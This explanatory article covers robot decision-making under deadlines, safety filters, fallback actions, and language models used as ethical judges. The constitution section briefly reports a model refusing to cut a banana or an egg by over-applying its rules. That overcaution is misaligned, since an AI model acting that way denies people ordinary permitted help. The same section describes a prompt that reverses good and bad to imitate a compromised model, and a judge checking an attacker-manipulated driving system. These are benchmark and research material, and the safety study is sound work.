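The fixed budget was slightly better when there was plenty of time but far worse when there wasn't. At the fastest setting, the model trained with the game paused lost every game by inaction, because a car hit the frog while the model was thinking. The model with the fixed budget lost 76% of games, all by making a wrong move. The model trained against the clock lost 19% of games by inaction and 12% by making a wrong move.

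The reward in training penalised wrong actions and missed deadlines equally, which is fine for a frog that endangers only itself. Designers who think knocking somebody over is worse than arriving too late to catch them would have to penalise wrong actions more heavily. The robot would then probably learn to think for longer and miss more deadlines.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs control over how fast the surroundings change, which nobody has in the physical world. A robot would have to train in a simulator and then cope with real people. The researchers also tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, in two-dimensional games with a few possible moves.

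### What a late answer would have been worth

In the illustration, the chance of success is the chance of being right multiplied by the chance of being in time. People who evaluate real systems might similarly measure how good the answers are and how often they arrive in time, then multiply the two. Barazandeh and colleagues tested whether this works.

Researchers gave Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated laboratory decisions in which it had to accept or reject a sample based on one, three or five noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 point, and rejecting a sample earned nothing. Every case also carried a tiny deduction for removing the sample. If an answer came late, the software rejected the sample. The model answered 1,200 cases twice, once directly and once with the option of thinking first. Because the cases were synthetic, the researchers could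 calculate the expected value of every answer, including those that a deadline would have discarded.

| With a deadline of 2.1 seconds | Direct answers | Thinking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers in time | 96% | 45% |
| Average value of all answers | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Value predicted by multiplying | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Average value of answers in time | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value actually delivered | 0.05 | 0.02 |

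Thinking mode delivered less than half as much value as answering directly, although multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrived in time makes it look better. That product is misleading because thinking mode's late answers were worth 0.25 on average, about five times as much as those in time. Of its answers that arrived in time, 96% involved no thinking. Answers with more than 400 tokens of thinking were worth 0.53 on average, but all of them were late.

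If *p* is the share of answers in time, multiplying overestimates the value by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (average value of late answers − average value of answers in time)

Here the gap between the predicted 0.07 and the delivered 0.02 is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002 = 0.05. In a repeat with 300 new cases, multiplying again overestimated the value of thinking, but this time thinking came out slightly ahead of the other mode, within the margin of error. The researchers can't say how much of the link between lateness and value comes from the thinking and how much from the difficulty of the cases. The error also depends on the fallback action. With one that accepted late samples, multiplying sometimes underestimated the value of thinking.

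In a separate test that scored simulated outcomes, thinking beat direct answers by 0.12 points per decision with a 60-second deadline but by almost nothing with a 2.1-second one. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, chose correctly in 88% of the hardest cases, but it also slowed down, from a median of 2.8 seconds on easy cases to 7.8 on hard ones. With a 2.1-second deadline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking delivered the most value of the configurations tested. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a faster and more expensive version of Opus did.

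Sharing a computer can make the delay much worse. When the number of simultaneous requests to a smaller model on one graphics processor rose from 8 to 56, the share of its answers produced with thinking that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1%. The processor produced three times as many tokens per second in total, so an engineer monitoring only that figure would have missed the delays. A care home with several robots on one server could have this problem in a fire, when all of them need answers at once.

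One remedy is to request a direct answer and a thinking answer together and use the thinking answer if it arrives in time. In a replay of recorded answers, this scored slightly higher than the better of the two modes alone, by 0.008 points per decision, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

Hardly any of this work involves moral tasks. The systems guide frogs across roads, steer snakes and sort imaginary samples, and their failures hurt nobody. Barazandeh and colleagues also cite Gaia2, a benchmark on which models did worse at higher reasoning effort when timing mattered, so the problem isn't limited to their own experiments. But moral decisions may differ in how quickly the answers improve, and nobody has measured a performance profile for them. Still, the finding that slow answers can be the valuable ones is a good reason to score a robot on the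 action it carried out in time, not on the answer it would eventually have given.

### Changing plans on the way

A robot can move before it finishes thinking. Wen and colleagues built an agent called AgileThinker that runs two language models in parallel. One keeps planning, while the other uses the unfinished plan and the latest observation to pick a move before the clock advances. When the time between moves fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planner's score on its own fell almost to zero. In Schneider and colleagues' games, the same arrangement lost 60% of its reward on familiar tasks under the harshest time pressure, compared with 18% for their trained model. They had built the arrangement on the model trained with the game paused, so neither half had been trained to work under time pressure.

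Robots that control their own movement often use a related method called model predictive control. The robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result, and plans again. The arm that had to obey laws worked this way. Replanning lets the robot correct its forecasts when people change course, but it can make the robot switch back and forth between two equally good plans, as the e-puck did.

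Suppose a robot is midway between two people, each 1.2 seconds' drive away, and has 2 seconds to reach one of them. If it drives straight to either, it has 0.8 seconds to spare. If it drives left for 0.3 seconds and then switches to the person on the right, it needs 0.3 seconds to get back to the middle and another 1.2 to reach that person, leaving only 0.2 seconds to spare. With perfect forecasts, the robot would stop switching when only one rescue was still possible. In practice, a slow turn or a small forecasting error could use up the last 0.2 seconds.

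The robot changes its mind because its score counts a rescue as a rescue, however much of the journey it has completed. Both plans therefore score the same as long as both can still succeed, and tiny measurement errors decide between them. A commitment rule prevents this by favouring the plan under way. The robot switches from plan *p* to plan *q* only if

*U*(*q*) − *U*(*p*) > *m*

where *m* is a margin large enough to cover the errors. If the plans are really equal and the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from pass to pass, a robot with no margin will change plans at least once in nine passes with a probability of 99.8%. With a margin of two standard deviations the probability is 19%, and with three it is about 1%.

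A commitment rule always leaves the robot with a plan, unlike the NAO robot's threshold, which enforced neither option when two were close. But it also makes the robot ignore improvements smaller than *m*, so choosing the margin means deciding how much avoidable risk to accept for steadiness. The margin shouldn't apply to hard constraints. If a child runs into the robot's path, the robot must abandon its plan however small the difference in the scores.

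Commitment keeps the robot on one rescue but doesn't determine which one it should start. A random choice gives both people an equal chance and takes almost no time. A fixed rule, such as always going left, would be as fast but could disadvantage the same resident every time if her usual chair is on the right. Leaving the choice to incidental details of the code is worse, as in the 2015 proofs, where the layout of a grid determined which of two people was always safe.

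There are good objections to a lottery. A family may find it hard to accept that a random number decided whom the robot tried to save, and may see the lottery as a way for the designers to avoid responsibility. A lottery is also fair only if the two claims are equal. The robot may have missed that one person is holding a handrail. If three people are in danger on one side and one on the other, an even draw gives the three the same weight as the one. Random behaviour is also harder to test, because the same emergency can end differently each time.

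A lottery seems defensible when the difference between the plans is smaller than the error in the forecasts. Picking the higher score would then amount to a random draw that nobody has checked for fairness. Where the robot can detect a real difference in risk, it should use it. The designers still have to decide how close two plans must be to count as equal, and the wider they set that band, the more real differences the robot will leave to chance. The robot should draw once, at the start of the emergency, and keep to the result unless the commitment rule or a hard constraint overrides it. If it drew again on every pass, it would start wavering again. It should also log the draw and the scores, so that an investigator can check that the plans were as close as the robot calculated.

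## What the robot does when time runs out

A robot needs a fallback action prepared in advance, and a trigger that doesn't wait for the planner, because the planner may crash or still be running its first rollout when the deadline comes. A rule for when to stop planning doesn't help in either case. Engineers usually provide the fallback and the trigger by splitting the control system into two layers. A slow layer works out the best action it can, and a fast, much simpler layer can block or replace that action.

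### A slow planner with a fast check

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the classic version, the simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A switch chooses between a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully and a simpler one that engineers can verify but that performs worse. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller reuses control laws from the older 747.

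The switch has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. If a robot is carrying a tray towards a seated resident, the last safe moment to switch is when the distance left equals the robot's braking distance. So on every cycle, the fast layer has to check whether the simple controller could still recover after the planner's proposed action.

A shield makes this check with a table. Designers describe the robot's surroundings as a finite set of states and specify what must never happen. A program then works backwards from the violations to find every state from which the robot cannot avoid one. At run time, the shield looks up each proposed action and replaces any that leads to one of those states. The lookup takes almost no time, but the table becomes enormous if the surroundings are complicated.

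A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. The designer picks a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command *u* only if

d*h*/d*t* (*x*, *u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which the command would change the safety margin, and γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly far from the limit, only slowly near it, and not at all at the limit. A robot that starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the limit.

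Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, so *h* is the distance in metres minus 0.5, and γ is 1 per second. If the robot drives straight at somebody who is standing still, it may travel at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. If the planner commands a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest speed that meets the condition. This calculation is small enough to repeat hundreds of times a second.

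The condition can become impossible to meet. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, then at a distance of 1.5 metres the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres per second. If a wall blocks its way, no command meets the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. Designers can account for walls and walking speeds in *h*, but finding a suitable function gets harder as the situation gets more complicated.

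### A learned filter for spills

Distance to a person is easy to put in a formula, but nobody knows how to write one for how close a bag of sweets is to spilling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to learn this from camera images. A world model predicts the next compressed state *z*′ after each action, and a classifier, which learned from labelled images, gives each state a margin ℓ(*z*) that is negative if something has already spilled. The filter's central quantity is

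*V*(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), max *V*(*z*′) }

where the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. *V* is the smallest margin the robot will reach from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If *V* is negative, a failure is coming whatever the robot does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Before each action, the filter predicts one step ahead. If *V* would stay above a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the robot takes the action that keeps *V* highest. In theory the threshold could be zero, but practitioners often set it higher to allow for numerical errors and delays.

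In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a replay of one failure, *V* turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they had already fallen. The researchers then compared their filter with one that capped a learned estimate of risk, using 50 starting positions.

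| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk capped at 0.10 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk capped at 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Learned filter based on *V* | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter cap prevented a few more accidents, but in most of those cases the robot got nothing done. The learned filter prevented more accidents and let the robot get more done, though a block still fell in one run out of five.

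The team also tested the filter on a real arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. With a badly trained controller, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. Adding the filter cut this to 4 runs, and in 3 of those the arm lost a single sweet. With a well-trained controller, the arm lost one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

The filter ran 15 times a second on the real arm, which leaves about 67 milliseconds per check. The law-abiding arm used the same world model, DINO-WM, but needed 12.5 seconds to plan each push. The filter is much faster because it predicts only one step. The long search through possible futures took place during training, and *V* stores the result.

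The filter is fast, but it can prevent only failures that the world model can predict. The training data therefore included 150 demonstrations in which the arm spilled the sweets. A care home could not collect 150 recordings of a robot letting residents fall, so a designer would have to rely on simulations or actors. The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, it started to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and *V* can add up. They would also have to compute *V* again for every new constraint.

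### A veto on ethical grounds

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues had put an ethical check in the same position in 2009. Their ethical governor, designed for armed military robots, sits between the weapon and the part of the system that proposes an attack. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

The governor checks each proposed attack against constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if at least one constraint requires the attack and none forbids it. The governor then searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that would hit the target with acceptable harm to civilians and their property. If there is none, the robot doesn't fire.

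Arkin's team demonstrated this in simulation with an uncrewed aircraft. They based one scenario on an event in Afghanistan in 2006, when fighters gathered at a cemetery for a funeral. In the simulation, the governor withheld permission to fire because a cemetery is a protected site. A few scenarios like this show that the rules work as written, but they don't give an error rate.

Holding fire is a fallback that is always available and takes no time. Arkin argued that a robot can hold fire more often than a soldier can, because it doesn't have to protect its own life and so needn't shoot first when it is unsure. This is an advantage over a frightened young soldier, but only if the robot correctly identifies what it is looking at.

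The simulation gave the governor facts such as what the target was and which sites were nearby. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey and other critics objected that no robot could reliably establish such facts on a battlefield, where it may have to tell a fighter from a civilian with a rifle or from a fighter trying to surrender. Cameras and image recognition have improved greatly since then, but surrender depends on a person's intent, so the objection is still serious. Requiring the robot to be very certain before firing only partly answers it, because that certainty depends on the same perception. Errors in perception and prediction caused most of the law-abiding arm's violations, even in a much easier setting.

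A veto also can't supply an action the planner failed to find. A veto suits a weapon, where the worst mistake is usually to act, but at the stairwell, a robot that can only refuse bad actions would refuse some and then let the person fall.

### What half a second costs on the road

For cars, engineers can calculate how much room a fallback needs. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances and accelerations. They point out that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. The rules are meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

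A car that follows another has to assume that the leader may brake hard at any moment. The follower takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it is still accelerating during that time, and it then brakes more gently than the leader. The smallest safe distance is

*d* = *v*(r)ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*(r) + ρ*a*)² / 2*b*(r) − *v*(f)² / 2*b*(f)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*(r) and *v*(f) are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, *b*(r) is the least braking it then applies and *b*(f) is the hardest braking by the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

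In this example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The values of *a*, *b*(r) and *b*(f) are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

| Response time | Distance before braking | Follower's braking distance | Leader's braking distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 50.0 m | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 25.0 m | 43.2 m |
| 1.0 s | 21.5 m | 66.1 m | 25.0 m | 62.6 m |
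| 2.0 s | 46.0 m | 84.5 m | 25.0 m | 105.5 m |

A robot's behaviour while it computes can matter almost as much as how long it takes. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 19 more metres of road if its response time rises from half a second to a full second. It would cover 10 of those metres at a steady speed in the extra half second. The other 9 or so come from the assumption that the car may speed up while it computes, which takes it further and makes it harder to stop. If the software holds the car's speed steady until it has decided, the car needs only 10 more metres.

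When the distance becomes unsafe, the follower must carry out what the model calls a proper response. It may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b*(r) until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the one in front. If the distance is safe now, the prepared braking will prevent a collision, and the car brakes before that stops being true. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling the same way and for cars driving towards each other, which share the responsibility for braking.

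The check is also quick. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each vehicle around it and obeys the strictest, so twice as many vehicles need only about twice as many calculations.

The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than *b*(f). The car can't measure this limit in advance, so to be certain, designers would have to treat every car ahead as if it could stop dead. In the example, that would raise the safe distance for a half-second response from 43 to 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. Setting *b*(f) at 8 m/s² instead of 9 means accepting some rear-end crashes in exchange for shorter gaps, so the choice is ethical as well as technical.

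### When stopping is the wrong fallback

The car's braking and the governor's refusal to fire are both ways of stopping, which is also the usual fallback for factory robots. According to Hyundai Robotics' *Main Safety Functions*, the emergency stop on the company's robot arms has priority over all other functions and immediately cuts power to the motors. This is hard to improve on for an arm bolted to the floor, because the main danger is the arm's own movement. The stop needs no forecast or ethical evaluation, and anyone can test it by pressing a button.

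Stopping fails if the danger comes from something other than the robot's own movement, as at the stairwell, and it can also put other people at risk. Indoors, a robot that freezes in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out. On the road, a driver who keeps a two-second gap at 20 metres per second is 40 metres behind the car in front. If that car brakes at 8 metres per second squared because its planner has missed a deadline, and the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 4, she would need a 45-metre gap to avoid a crash, so she hits it. Under the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, she is responsible. But a manufacturer whose cars brake hard whenever their software runs late would still be causing crashes it could prevent. Braking more gently would often be enough, which is another reason for a robot car to keep a long distance from the car ahead.

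Finally, stopping can be dangerous if the robot has to balance. A humanoid stays upright because its motors keep correcting its posture, so it falls when somebody cuts the power. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem with Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot. Early versions had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over if it lost contact with the controller.

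Agility then gave the robot a dedicated onboard safety computer that can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it only afterwards. The robot therefore has to keep balancing throughout the stop, and a fault in the balancing system could still make it fall.

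The safety computer meets performance level d, an industrial reliability grade that requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The grade covers failures of the safety function, not poor choices about when to use it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same distinction for cars. A car is functionally safe if its electronics and software work as they should, but it can still drive into people if the logic they carry out is bad.

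### A humanoid that sits down

Until now, Agility has dealt with the remaining risk by keeping every Digit it deploys behind physical barriers, away from people. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, who then worked for the company, said, "There are zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots." Agility defines a cooperatively safe robot as one that can share a space with people, at a safe distance and without barriers. Robots that handle the same object as a person at the same time must meet a stricter standard, which Wise calls collaborative safety.

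Agility Robotics announced its newest model, Digit 5, in September 2026 and says it will be cooperatively safe (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work at Scale*, 2026). The announcement lists the robot's responses to people as "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). In the promotional video, Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is a programmed fallback, though Tangermann compares it to cowering.

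Digit 5's response depends on how close a person is. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the robot moves aside or waits for people to pass when they are still far away, and may squat down if they come very close. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*, it can also slow down first and can switch off its motors when it sits. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses and that the robot uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do. The design therefore has the same two layers as the simplex architecture, but with several fallbacks instead of one.

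Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, so if it toppled while standing, it could hit somebody nearly 2 metres away. Once it is sitting, it has a much shorter distance to fall, and cutting the power is no longer dangerous.

But the robot has to finish sitting down before the person arrives. Somebody who comes round a corner 2 metres away at 1.4 metres per second reaches the robot in about 1.4 seconds, and in that time it has to detect them and lower itself while balancing. A seated robot is also a low obstacle in an aisle, which may be fine among trained warehouse staff but not among people with walking frames. Sitting down doesn't help at the stairwell either, because Agility designed these responses to stop the robot from hurting people, not to make it help them.

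Evidence from customers won't be available until after early access begins in the first half of 2027. techAU sensibly cautions that the safety claims still have to hold up in practice.

Standards bodies are at a similar stage. IEEE's (2025) report on humanoid standards finds that most existing robot standards assume the robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The case for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, identifies gaps in three existing ones. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover factories.

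The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial robots that balance by active control, whether they have legs or wheels. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it should be ready around mid-2028. ISO lists it as a draft under committee review. Agility is helping to write it, as manufacturers commonly do. The company knows more than most about how these robots fail, but it would also benefit from a standard that its own design can meet.

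All this concerns factories and warehouses. Agility expects that robots in shops and homes will need far more advanced technology, and stronger evidence, before anyone can call them safe. Designers won't find guidance in ISO 25785-1 on how a humanoid should fail near a frail care-home resident.

### One fallback or several

Digit's graded responses raise the question of whether a robot should always fall back on the same action or choose one that fits the situation. A fixed fallback is quick and easy to test. Choosing gives a better result if the robot recognises the situation correctly, but the robot has to do this when it has the least time.

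Suppose a care robot's planner misses 100 deadlines. In 90 of these cases the robot is the danger and should stop. In the other 10, somebody is in danger from something else and the robot should call out. A robot that always stops takes the right action 90 times. A robot that identifies the kind of emergency with 95% accuracy is right 95 times, but at 85% accuracy it is right only 85 times, which is worse than always stopping. If both mistakes are equally bad, choosing by context is better only when the robot misjudges fewer cases than it would get wrong by always stopping. If driving into somebody is worse than failing to warn them, the robot has to be even more accurate.

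A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the harm a wrong choice can do. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. Instead of staying where it was, the robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a side impact, and Cruise explained in a recall notice that the software had mistaken the crash for one.

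Designers can reduce the time pressure by having the robot choose its fallback early. On each pass, the robot adopts a new plan only if it has already found a fallback that would work from wherever the plan leads. If the next pass overruns, it carries out the stored fallback. Model-predictive shielding, which Nakamura and colleagues mention as a common type of safety filter, works roughly this way. The proof for the following car has the same structure.

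| Fallback | What the robot must work out at the deadline | What designers can guarantee | What they can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | The motors stop driving the robot within a known time | That it stays upright, or that stopping helps |
| Controlled stop | How to keep its balance | It halts without falling if its hardware works and the floor is as expected | That people are safe from other dangers |
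| Action chosen by context | What kind of emergency it is in | Each action works in the emergency it was made for | That the robot picks the right one |
| Stored fallback, updated on each pass | Nothing new | The action stays possible as long as people move within the assumed limits | What happens if they exceed them |

A robot can use some fallbacks together. It can stop and call out at the same time, because its loudspeaker works whether or not its wheels are turning. The robot that misses 100 deadlines would then do the right thing in both kinds of emergency. Residents may learn to ignore warnings if they hear needless ones, but a needless warning usually does less harm than a needless shove.

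At the stairwell, the robot could store a spoken warning as its fallback as soon as it has measured the person's position and speed. It then has until the 1.8-second mark to decide whether to block the way. If it hasn't decided by then, a timer that runs independently of the planner starts the warning. The warning needs 0.8 seconds to take effect, which leaves 0.4 seconds before the person reaches the edge. Engineers can verify that the timer and loudspeaker work, but not that the person will listen. For a resident who is hard of hearing, the carers could have the robot flash its lights as well.

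## Language and vision models as ethical judges inside robots

Prepared warnings and braking rules cover dangers that somebody foresaw, but a home contains many that nobody listed. A toy on a stair can cause a fall, and a glass of bleach beside a glass of juice can poison somebody. A simulator that predicts only movement and collisions would not flag either danger, because the objects are standing still.

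Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can often recognise such hazards without a separate rule for each, because they learned from enormous collections of human writing and pictures. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call common-sense limits of this kind "semantic safety" in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. Such a model could be a useful judge for a robot, provided its answer arrives in time and the robot acts on it.

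### One model to plan, another to move

Large language and vision models usually take too long to control motors directly, so developers commonly pair a reasoning model with an action model. Google DeepMind introduced such a pair in *Gemini Robotics* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the newest version. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, monitors the room, handles conversation with people, and plans tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The action model turns camera images and instructions into movements of a humanoid's whole body.

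Figure, which makes humanoid robots, published the speeds of the two models in its Helix system in February 2025. The slow model updates 7 to 9 times a second and the fast one sends 200 commands a second, so the robot carries out about 25 commands for each update. The slow model steers the fast one with a list of numbers, which nobody could read as a judgement.

A written answer takes far longer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put moral dilemmas to 12 models in *ABHBench* and report 309,027 queries in about 369 hours, or about 4.3 seconds each. This average is rough because the total may include other processing and some queries may have run in parallel. After 4.3 seconds, the person near the stairwell would already have reached the edge. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 also took several seconds over its simulated laboratory decisions.

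Smaller models answer faster but judge less well. In Jindal and colleagues' written scenarios, GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury and 19% lower at recognising severe injuries. The gaps between the larger and smaller Claude and Gemini models were narrower.

Running a model on a remote server can add further delay. According to Parada, one version of the action model runs on the robot itself, for places with a slow connection or none. If the reasoning model runs on a remote server, such a robot could still move after losing the connection, but it would lose access to the model that judges its actions.

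ER 2 can also stop the robot when somebody comes too close. Google DeepMind cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a robot that works near people still needs a simpler safety filter beneath the model.

### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the robot's software puts in front of each question to the model. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such rules together with ASIMOV, a benchmark for testing them:

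1. They took a real picture from recordings of robots and people doing everyday tasks.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
3. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the picture, with desirable, undesirable and neutral instructions for each.
4. It also wrote rules that would prevent the undesirable actions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

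Context can reverse the right answer. Cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dining table. The researchers generated further questions from injury reports and science fiction. People supplied the reference judgements for 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set. The training set has about 2.9 million instructions and no human judgements.

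To improve a rule, a language model invented a situation in which following it would have a bad result, then amended the rule to cover that situation. For example, a robot forbidden to injure humans could refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the model changed the rule to require minimising harm instead. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable.

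| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Prompt that reverses good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under the reversing prompt, the model was instructed to treat good as bad but still to follow any constitution strictly. This imitates a compromised model and shows how much of the judgement comes from the rules. Most of the gain in the last column comes from this condition. With the normal prompt, the best constitution in the table added only 4.1 percentage points. Even that comparison is uneven, because the model was asked whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no constitution, but whether the instruction broke a rule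 when it had one.

The same rules can also have opposite effects on different models. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people from 90.6% to 92.0% but lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%. Six generated rules raised Gemini's agreement to 94.7%. People had labelled only 163 of these questions, so a two-point difference may come from three or four answers.

Long constitutions take time to process. The longest one in the table would take up roughly 75,000 tokens, assuming about four characters per token. That is more than half of the 128,000 tokens that ER 2 accepts according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The science-fiction rules scored 2.6 points lower on average but are about a seventeenth as long, so they seem the better choice for a robot that must act quickly.

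Rules in ordinary language also need interpreting. In a live video demonstration, the model correctly allowed somebody to cut a banana and rejected cutting a hand. In another session it rejected cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider this a moral judgement on which people disagree, not a plain mistake.

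They also tested a second model as a check on a driving system that an attacker had already manipulated. With some constitutions, it caught the dangerous command in all seven situations. But every command in that test was dangerous, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

### Finding the last moment to step in

ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal and colleagues released in September 2025, added a question about how late a robot can act and still prevent an injury. An AI system used injury reports to generate 287 video clips of 5 to 10 seconds, each showing a safe situation becoming dangerous. Five people watched each clip and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. The researchers kept only clips for which the five marked times had a standard deviation below one second. This makes the reference times more reliable but leaves out the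 accidents that people find hardest to time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from the reference by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second of it in 56% of the clips. At the stairwell, a robot that places the 1.8-second deadline 0.75 seconds too early loses half its 1.5 seconds of computing time. If it places the deadline 0.75 seconds too late and waits until then, it gets into position 0.75 seconds after the fall. The average error doesn't distinguish early answers from late ones, so the researchers also examined them separately, and found that Gemini tended to step in earlier than GPT-5.

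These questions were about finished clips, so a model could use what happens afterwards to find the moment, whereas a robot has to recognise it without seeing the rest. The models were also worse at recognising danger in video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and a smaller amount for Gemini.

Google DeepMind has since moved from asking models about scenes to testing their decisions during a task. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July 2026, measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google reports significant gains on separate benchmarks for following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, though the company was assessing its own model.

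*LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark for robots controlled by general-purpose models, and tests six such models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Their harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. Because the benchmark is designed to expose risks, these rates don't predict how often a robot would do harm on an ordinary day, but even the lowest is about one in eleven. The paper proposes a safety layer that designers can add to nearly any such robot, whichever model controls it.

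### When the model is wrong about the physics

These models are better at recognising a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it. In the written injury scenarios, the best models correctly judged the effect of a proposed action 74% of the time and the severity of the injury still expected after it 66% of the time. A robot relying on such a model could notice the pill in the child's mouth and still choose a response that made matters worse.

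Jindal and colleagues also gave models 164 pictures with a description of a robot's physical limits, and told them to point to objects the robot could handle safely. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. In one case, the robot's simple clamp could not hold objects whose weight would make them swing round. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all pointed to an unsafe place to grip. The answer is a pair of coordinates, with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong.

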